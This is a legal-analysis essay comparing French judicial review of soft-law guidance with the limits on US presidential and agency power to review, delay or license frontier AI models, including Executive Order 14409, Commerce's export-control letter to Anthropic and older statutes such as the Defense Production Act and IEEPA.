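On 21 March 2016, the Council of State extended review to the softer texts of regulators in two decisions. In *Fairvesta*, the financial markets authority had issued press releases urging investors to be careful about certain property investments. In *Société NC Numericable*, the competition authority had taken the position that a condition it had imposed in a 2012 merger decision no longer served any purpose. Neither text ordered the applicant to do anything. The judges held that companies could challenge a regulator's opinions, recommendations, warnings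 and positions if these were mandatory, were likely to have notable effects, especially economic ones, or aimed to influence people's behaviour significantly. They allowed both companies to sue but rejected their claims.

Winning a case is harder than having it admitted. Sée's *Recours contre un acte de droit souple* discusses a November 2016 ruling on a television message about Down's syndrome and the broadcasting regulator's reaction to it, and describes the court as flexible about admitting the action but superficial in reviewing its merits. In *Numericable*, by contrast, the judges fully reviewed the competition authority's analysis, according to the court's newsletter, *La Lettre de la justice administrative*.

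Four years later the Council of State adopted a test for all public authorities, including ministries. In December 2017 the border police had circulated a note about what they called widespread fraud in Guinean civil status documents, advising officials to give an unfavourable opinion on every Guinean birth certificate they examined. GISTI, an association that supports immigrants, asked for the note to be annulled. The interior minister replied that nobody could challenge such a note.

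The Council of State disagreed in *Groupe d'information et de soutien des immigré.e.s* (GISTI, 2020). It held that anyone with an interest can challenge general documents from public authorities, "matérialisés ou non" (in material form or not), if they may have notable effects on people other than the officials who apply them. Mandatory documents and guidelines have such effects by definition. A challenge succeeds if, among other things, the document lays down a new rule that its author had no power to make, misreads the law or serves to apply an unlawful rule. GISTI still lost, because the judges read the note as leaving officials free to examine each application individually, as the Civil Code required. Touzeil-Divina, in *Un nouveau « recours GISTI » contre les lignes directrices*, notes that administrative guidelines are increasingly open to challenge because of their notable effects.

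A week later, on 19 June 2020, challengers won on this kind of point in *Association des agences-conseils en communication et autres* (2020). Nine trade bodies from advertising, online retail and publishing had attacked the CNIL's guidelines on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The Council of State accepted that the CNIL could issue guidelines to help companies comply with the law. But the CNIL had also written that consent was not valid if refusing caused a major disadvantage, such as losing access to the site. The judges treated this as a general and absolute ban on "cookie walls", which block visitors who refuse tracking. They held that the CNIL could not use guidelines to derive such a ban solely from the requirement that consent be free.

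The judges annulled that one paragraph, which had in effect imposed a ban, and upheld the rest. The CNIL had also recommended a maximum life of thirteen months for certain audience-measuring cookies. It had no power to make new law on either subject, but the judges read the thirteen-month limit as non-binding advice and let it stand.

### An unpublished framework for AI releases

Suppose the French economy ministry e-mails six AI developers an unpublished "voluntary release framework", asking them to give a state laboratory access to each new model thirty days before release. On the last page, the ministry adds that ministries will consider participation when they buy software.

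The ministry could not defeat a challenge merely by pointing to the word "voluntary" or the lack of publication. The GISTI test depends on the document's likely effects, and the sentence on purchasing probably makes those effects notable because it gives a developer with public customers a strong reason to comply. Without that sentence, the outcome would be less certain. The developer could point to the *Numericable* test, which includes texts meant to influence behaviour, but that ruling concerned regulators and the GISTI test does not repeat this language.

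If the ministry kept the framework secret, the two-month limit for challenging it would probably not start, because it normally runs from publication. French law also treats ministers' circulars and instructions as repealed if they are not published within four months. If the framework counted as one, the ministry could not rely on it against a developer.

Any of the six developers would have standing to sue. A competitor that the ministry had left out probably would too, and could argue unequal treatment in public purchasing. An association such as La Quadrature du Net would have to show that the framework affected the digital freedoms it defends, for instance by delaying models that anyone can download. It would also need the text, or at least proof that it existed. It could request a copy under the law on access to administrative documents, though the ministry might invoke national security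 or trade secrets. A leaked copy would be enough to file the case, and the judges can order the ministry to produce the original.

Because the framework applies generally and comes from a minister, a challenge to it would go straight to the Council of State. A letter refusing a contract to one developer would be an individual decision, so a challenge to the letter would start in an administrative court.

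The best ground for annulment would be lack of power. Like the thirty-day review with fines, the framework would need a statute and might conflict with the EU's AI Act if the thirty days were compulsory in practice. The minister would also lack the power because French ministers have no general power to make regulations. Without authority from a statute or decree, they can do little more than organise their own departments.

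The ministry would argue that thirty days was only a recommendation, like the thirteen months for cookies. That argument would be convincing if buyers could still choose a developer that had declined to participate and officials examined each bid individually, but much weaker if the framework told officials to exclude non-participants. In that case, the judges would probably annul the instruction to exclude and leave the request for early access in place, as they left most of the cookie guidelines.

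The developer could also ask for suspension while it waited for a ruling. In July 2025, the Council of State rejected an appeal against the suspension of an internal note on collecting information about foreigners lawfully in France. A company that sells to the state may still hesitate to sue it over a framework the company could decline, while an association would have less to lose. Even after an annulment, officials could quietly prefer developers that had taken part. A developer that lost a contract that way would have to challenge the award and prove the preference.

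## What a US president can order on frontier AI without a statute

The US Constitution gives the federal government's legislative powers to Congress. It has no equivalent of France's Article 37, which leaves to the executive every subject not reserved for statute, so a president cannot regulate companies merely because Congress has left a subject alone. Without a statute, a president can usually lawfully give orders to the government's own staff but not to private companies.

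### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), began as a wage dispute between the steel companies and their union. They could not agree on a new contract in late 1951, and after months of federal mediation the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. The United States was at war in Korea, and President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops because nearly all weapons needed steel. A few hours before the strike, he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

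Truman could instead have asked a court, under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, to delay the strike for up to eighty days. While writing that act, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in an emergency and had rejected the idea.

On 2 June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue an order must come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure. The president's command of the armed forces did not let him take over factories at home to settle a labour dispute, and his duty to carry out the laws did not give him the power to make them. Truman returned the mills, and the strike lasted more than seven weeks.

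Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but gave his own reasons, which later courts have relied on more than Black's. He thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer is uncertain and tends to depend on events more than on legal theory.
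- If the act goes against the express or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can then uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress.

Jackson placed the steel seizure at the lowest ebb, because Congress had laid down other ways of dealing with strikes.

If a president ordered every developer to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model and cited no statute, the order would fail at once on Black's reasoning. On Jackson's, it would fall into the zone of twilight, since Congress has neither created nor forbidden federal licensing of AI models, and the government would at least have an argument. Its best precedent might be *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president suspend private claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the American hostages. The Court relied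 partly on Congress's long toleration of such settlements. Presidents have no comparable history of licensing software on their own authority, and a bargain with a foreign government is much closer to their constitutional role than the release of a commercial product. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* likewise predicts that the courts would immediately frustrate a permit scheme without plausible statutory backing, even with a Supreme Court majority friendly to Trump.

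### Directing, buying, asking and commanding

Directing federal agencies is the safest use of an order, but the president cannot give an agency a power that its statutes do not grant, or spend money that Congress has set aside for something else.

The government is also a very large customer, and a president can set terms for what it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Tillipman (2026) explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the White House budget office turned the order into guidance, and that the Energy Department then told its contracting officers to put a matching clause in contracts and pass it down to subcontractors at every tier. A developer that dislikes the clause can sell to other customers. But courts sometimes find that a purchasing condition is really a regulation. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck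 down Bill Clinton's order denying large contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labour law allowed employers to do this, and the court held that Clinton was using the government's purchases to change that law.

A president needs no special power to ask a company to cooperate, because the company can refuse. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has worked this way since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It tests models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

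A president needs a statute to command a private company, unless one of the president's few independent powers covers the command. Truman's order to the steel companies was a command, and so was the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, which is why the department cited an export control statute.

In practice these categories overlap, since a company may treat a request as a command if it fears the consequences of refusing. Most of the argument about Order 14409 is about this overlap.

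### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump's failure to name a statute in the order matters less than it might seem. His 2025 order on exporting American AI, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, does cite one, section 301 of title 3 of the US Code. But that section only lets presidents delegate their existing functions to officials, so it would not support a duty on a private company either.

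Section 1 of Order 14409 sets a policy of promoting AI and security by working "collaboratively with the private sector". Section 1 imposes no duties.

Section 2 is about the government's own defences. Trump gave the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), the committee that oversees national security systems and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) thirty days to prioritise cyber defence. CISA was to issue binding directives, which apply to federal civilian agencies but not to companies. It was also to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry, again on a voluntary basis, to find software flaws and coordinate the fixes. Other officials were to look for grant money and hire more security specialists.

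Section 3 describes the scheme for frontier models, which the agencies had sixty days to set up. Under section 3(a), they develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and become covered frontier models. Tillipman points out that the order doesn't require the developer to request this decision. The NSA could therefore designate a model whose developer had not volunteered, though the order attaches no penalty to the designation.

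Under section 3(b), the agencies design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to thirty days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The thirty days end when the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, although many people describe the period as a review before public release. Just Security notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long early access may last. A model could therefore stay restricted to trusted partners indefinitely if the developer and the government agreed.

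Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as a source of licensing power, but a department can still use powers that Congress gave it elsewhere. Section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers. Commerce's letter to Anthropic, sent ten days after Trump signed the order, went against the spirit of the disclaimer but did not breach its text, because Commerce was relying on a statute.

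In section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. A president can set priorities for prosecutors but cannot create a crime. Under section 5, the order is subject to existing law and available funds, and nobody can enforce it against the government. Even a developer that fully followed the framework would therefore have no right under the order to a prompt decision or an explanation.

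A developer could ignore every line of Order 14409 without breaking any law, so the order itself hardly needed a statute.

### From 90 days to 30

The White House had planned to sign the order earlier, on the afternoon of 21 May 2026, and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead.

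The text the president declined to sign already contained the licensing disclaimer. It differed from the final order mainly in the length of government access, which it set at 90 days, a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, and it was unclear whether CAISI had the staff to examine them all.

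Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged Trump a few days earlier to make testing mandatory, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly wanted the order signed. Politico published the draft on 22 May. On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text with the access period cut to 30 days, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

A few phone calls had thus changed a central term of US policy on frontier models within twelve days. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that as long as policy depends on whom the president spoke to last, stability will have to come from Congress. They also thought the postponement was a mistake even for opponents of regulation, because the government would still get access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed with each case. Events over the next month gave their view some support.

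### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce letter, it launched the model only for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". It had also told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events.

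The delay lasted only twelve days by these dates, but it happened before the voluntary framework existed. The agencies had until 1 August to design it. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request for a staged release, but no published rule specified what officials were looking for or what would happen if they were not satisfied.

The framework that the administration reportedly finished in August did little to clarify the process. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. The public also lost a source of information when, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tillipman, officials told CAISI a week after the signing to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect.

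### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that Trump has built what amounts to a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress. It says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when it can be released to the public. It worries mainly about abuse. Because the rules are secret, the administration could in theory treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. Still, the Center accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

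The administration describes the same policy as deregulation. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents Order 14409 as the latest in a series of steps that began when Trump eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, signed another order and announced a voluntary accord. Six firms signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating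 ambition*, summarizes the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The text of the order supports the administration, since OpenAI could have gone ahead with its planned open launch without breaking any rule. The stronger evidence for the Center's reading is what companies had reason to fear. The Commerce letter showed that the government was able and willing to force a leading model off the market within days, and OpenAI was about to launch a rival model. The letter is still weaker evidence than it first appears, because by one account Anthropic had the government's approval when it released Fable 5, so the letter did not punish a developer for refusing to cooperate.

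Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department led the government to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and order all agencies to stop using its technology. A court later temporarily blocked both measures. Tillipman thinks that every other frontier developer had by then seen the consequences of defying the government. A few days after signing Order 14409, Trump issued a national security memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

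Tillipman also describes how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without anyone announcing it. An agency might first give bidders a higher technical score if the government has evaluated their models, and later accept only those bidders. She compares this with FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services, which started as guidance from the budget office, became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and was finally written into statute. Contractors would also impose the requirement on their suppliers, so it could reach a developer that had never signed a federal contract. None of this need conflict with section 3(c), because refusing to buy a model is different from forbidding its release.

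The large developers' willingness to cooperate weakens the licensing argument, because it is hard to tell whether a company could have refused government involvement that it wanted. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access, and Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic also welcomed it. On the day of the signing, OpenAI published its own paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security suggests that the leading companies could protect their position against smaller rivals by helping to write the rules and choose the trusted partners.

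"Licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch, where the public got the model only after the government agreed. The term is harder to defend for the whole system. A licence is mandatory, and no developer is known to have tested whether requests under the framework are mandatory by refusing one and releasing its model anyway. If one did, the government would have to accept the refusal or find a statute that lets it enforce the request.

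### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump issued an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The administration considers a patchwork of state rules a burden on the industry. The order's authority clause uses the same general formula as the one in Order 14409 and names no particular statute.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Under the supremacy clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. An executive order is none of these, so it can displace a state law only if it carries out a statute that allows this. Congress had recently declined to pass such a statute, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If Trump had declared the state laws void, his power would have been close to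 the lowest ebb on Jackson's scale.

Trump gave instructions to federal officials. The Attorney General was to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous and make states with such laws ineligible for some leftover broadband money. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to look for ways federal rules might override state ones. Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill for a uniform federal framework, the only one of these steps that could displace the state laws across the board.

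The president can lawfully give all of these instructions, but agencies need powers to carry them out that the order cannot give them. An agency can attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has given it the discretion to do so. The Federal Communications Commission can override state law only on subjects its statutes cover, and it is doubtful that these include AI models.

The litigation task force has a similar problem. The judge in each of its cases has to decide whether the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and the president's dislike of the law is irrelevant. Without a federal AI statute, the government's main argument is that the Constitution stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very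 small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. A law that treats every frontier developer alike, wherever it is based, resembles the pork law. The order may still discourage states that need federal money from regulating AI. But California's statute on frontier models took effect in January 2026, a few weeks after Trump signed the order, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027.

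### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced on social media a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, that would coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

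Neither Trump's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force, as the press reported it, nor the coverage itself mentioned a legal basis. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) said that he had not specified what powers the force would have. The order he had signed five days before the announcement, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), opens with the usual reference to the Constitution and the laws.

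A president does not need a statute to have subordinates meet and coordinate, much as a French prime minister can create an advisory council by decree. The task force Trump has announced has no power of its own over companies, but its members bring theirs. The FTC, for example, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices under a statute Congress passed in 1914. If it sent a developer a demand, the demand's lawfulness would depend on that statute, not on the task force. If the task force itself ordered a developer to delay a model, no statute would authorize the order, based on what Trump has announced.

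### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also asked them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. At first neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied the request.

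*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that over several months Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. It also reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that the administration asked the companies to pause. It was unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December, however, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

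None of these accounts cites a legal authority for the request, and a request does not need one. The uncertainty about whether every company paused suggests that the companies understood it as a request. An order would need legal authority, because it would command private companies to stop research on their own computers. It would also raise First Amendment free speech problems, since the results would normally appear in papers and software. The government could point out that codes are closer to national defence than steel wages were, but Truman lost the steel case during a war, despite a plausible claim that soldiers would suffer.

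VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but approves of it as "smart, proactive thinking". If "rejected" means that a developer asked for an opinion and chose to follow it, the NSA needed no statute. Officials did need a statute if they told a developer that it could not release its model, and neither Order 14409 nor the NSA's role in it would have been enough.

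## Whether existing US statutes cover binding orders on frontier AI

Congress has not passed a statute that lets the executive license AI models or stop their release. Presidents and departments that wanted to bind developers have therefore relied on older statutes on defence production, foreign emergencies and exports. In each case, the dispute is over whether decades-old or very general wording covers a new technology.

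### The Defense Production Act

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to perform defence contracts before their other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" in order to administer the Act, expressly including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

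Biden relied on the Act for the main duty that Order 14110 placed on developers. He told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could seriously endanger national security. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company had to describe its training plans, its safety tests and its protection of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but Biden left office before it adopted a final rule, and Trump then revoked the order.

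Critics objected that Congress wrote the Act to get goods made, and that Biden was using it to supervise a product meant mostly for civilians. The country had no shortage of AI models, and the reports covered models that the armed forces might never buy. But section 705 does not require an emergency or a defence contract, and Commerce had long used it to send compulsory surveys to manufacturers. The armed forces may come to depend on AI as they do on microchips, so a government can reasonably want to know how capable the models are and how well companies guard them. This is a good defence of an occasional survey, but permanent quarterly reporting on safety tests is harder to describe as a study of industrial capacity.

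A duty to report is much weaker than a duty to obtain permission. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act could require a developer to fill a Defense Department order for a model before other orders, but it is a poor basis for forbidding a release. Its allocation power comes closest, but the president may use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence. A developer can serve one more customer at little cost, so a model is not scarce in the usual sense, although the chips that run it may be.

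Most of the Act is also temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so an order made under section 101 after that date is valid only if a later renewal covers it. The power to demand information may last longer, because section 705 grants it while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Act's expiry clause also covers section 705, so a company could dispute the extra two years.

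### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

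Trump and Biden both used IEEPA to learn who was renting American computers. On 19 January 2021, Trump told Commerce to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In Order 14110, Biden added a duty to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed rules for both in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Biden left office. The rules fit IEEPA well because every transaction they covered had a foreign customer. It would be very hard to apply the same powers to a developer's sales to Americans.

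IEEPA might support a ban on serving particular foreigners. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review notes. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the president's powers under the act. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to shut down TikTok. A chatbot's written answers look much like informational materials, although a court might distinguish text that people write for one another from text that a company's software generates on request.

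The Supreme Court has since read IEEPA narrowly. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). On 20 February 2026 the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the core of the opinion is that a power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote a dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined (National Agricultural Law Center, *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*).

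The ruling does not affect the ordinary sanctions power, so a president may still forbid dealings with a foreign company. It is relevant to AI because of how the Court treated a president's claim to a large new power based on a general verb in an old statute. Commerce's case against Anthropic depends on a similar reading of the word "export".

### The major questions doctrine

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to push power stations away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the statute. The Court is especially skeptical when an agency finds the power in a statute that nobody had used that way before, or when Congress has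 declined to grant that power.

Whether the doctrine also binds the president is less settled. Federal appeals courts disagreed in cases over Biden's order requiring government contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. The Fifth Circuit applied the doctrine to the order in 2022. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that it restrains agencies and not presidents, but later vacated that ruling because Biden had ended the requirement. One argument for exempting presidents is that voters can remove them, unlike agencies, which are not elected. The counterargument is that the doctrine protects Congress's power to legislate, which a president can take over as easily as an agency can.

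*Learning Resources* did not settle whether the major questions doctrine applies to presidents in emergencies and foreign affairs. The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* describes how the companies that sued called the tariffs a major question, while the government replied that the case was about foreign affairs and emergencies, where presidents need room to act. Chief Justice John Roberts applied the doctrine to Trump and rejected an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on this. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, therefore lists only parts of Roberts's opinion as the majority's. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to rule out the tariffs, and the dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

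An order requiring every developer to get a federal licence before releasing a frontier model would raise a major question. The industry is one of the largest in the country, Congress has debated such licences without creating them, and neither the Defense Production Act nor IEEPA mentions anything similar. At least three justices would require clear authorisation from Congress, and the three liberal justices could find the existing statutory text insufficient without relying on the major questions doctrine. The government would have a better chance of defending an order that covered only foreign users of American models, because it could rely on the president's role in foreign affairs and on a statute that does mention licences.

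### The export statute and the letter to Anthropic

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements it through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover intangible know-how as well as machines, so the statute is a more natural basis for controlling AI than the other two.

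Commerce used its export-control power on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from Secretary Lutnick requiring a licence before it exported the Mythos or Fable models to any country or gave any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The term "foreign person" covers everybody except US citizens, permanent residents and a few protected groups, so it included some of Anthropic's engineers in California. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

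The letter was an is-informed letter, which Commerce regularly sends to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, often before it publishes a wider rule. But those letters usually concern sales to particular buyers in China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick's order went further than either the regulation or the section of the statute he cited as his authority.

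Paragraph (b) of the regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22 (*Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers*), allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries under embargo or on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The risk can be either that the item will serve a defined military use, such as developing or operating weapons in support of a body like the GRU, Russia's military intelligence directorate, or that such a body, wherever it is based, will obtain it.

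Lutnick applied this to every foreigner in the world, including the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Commerce could defend the breadth by arguing that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Singapore or Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gives the finding of risk some factual basis. Still, the regulation refers to specific exports, and a requirement that covers all of them everywhere leaves the word "specific" with very little meaning.

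50 U.S.C. 4817(a), in *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the president to run a continuing process, with several departments, to identify emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security". The process must consider what other countries are developing and how controls would affect American research, and it must include public notice and a comment period. Subsection (b)(1) requires Commerce to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", including through interim measures "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

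Congress therefore clearly authorised private letters, but it is doubtful whether anyone had identified these models as an emerging technology before Lutnick sent his. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him this as one of twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They also asked whether other available models had the same capabilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

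Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). This is a fair answer for the regulation on military intelligence, which does not mention other departments. But it damages the case for relying on the section on emerging technologies, because the government identifies those technologies through an interagency process.

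Under subsection (b), even an interim measure applies to technology that the government has already identified. This weighs against any argument by Commerce that interim letters exist for urgent cases and that months of public comment would defeat their purpose. Commerce could more plausibly point to November 2018, when it asked for public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but that request only asked whether a broad field should count and did not decide that it does.

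### Whether answering a prompt exports a model

A licence requirement for exports binds a company only when it exports something. BIS's *Export* defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States and "releasing" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's home country. Under BIS's *Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing.

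How these rules apply depends on the person using the model. Consider a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office who works directly with Fable's weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the actual technology, and the Harvard Law Review also says that giving access to them is probably a release. A licence requirement for that engineer would therefore stand a good chance in court. Rozenshtein adds that it might also be unwise, since it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

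A Canadian lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable to shorten a contract never sees the model's weights, source code or design. The request goes to a server, which sends back a few paragraphs, and the model stays on the server. To restrict this use, Commerce must either treat it as a transfer of the model or treat the paragraphs as controlled technology.

BIS's past statements make the first theory difficult to defend. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user did not receive the technology or the source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that merely theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. An agency may change its position, but it normally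 has to acknowledge and explain the change, and Lutnick did neither in his letter.

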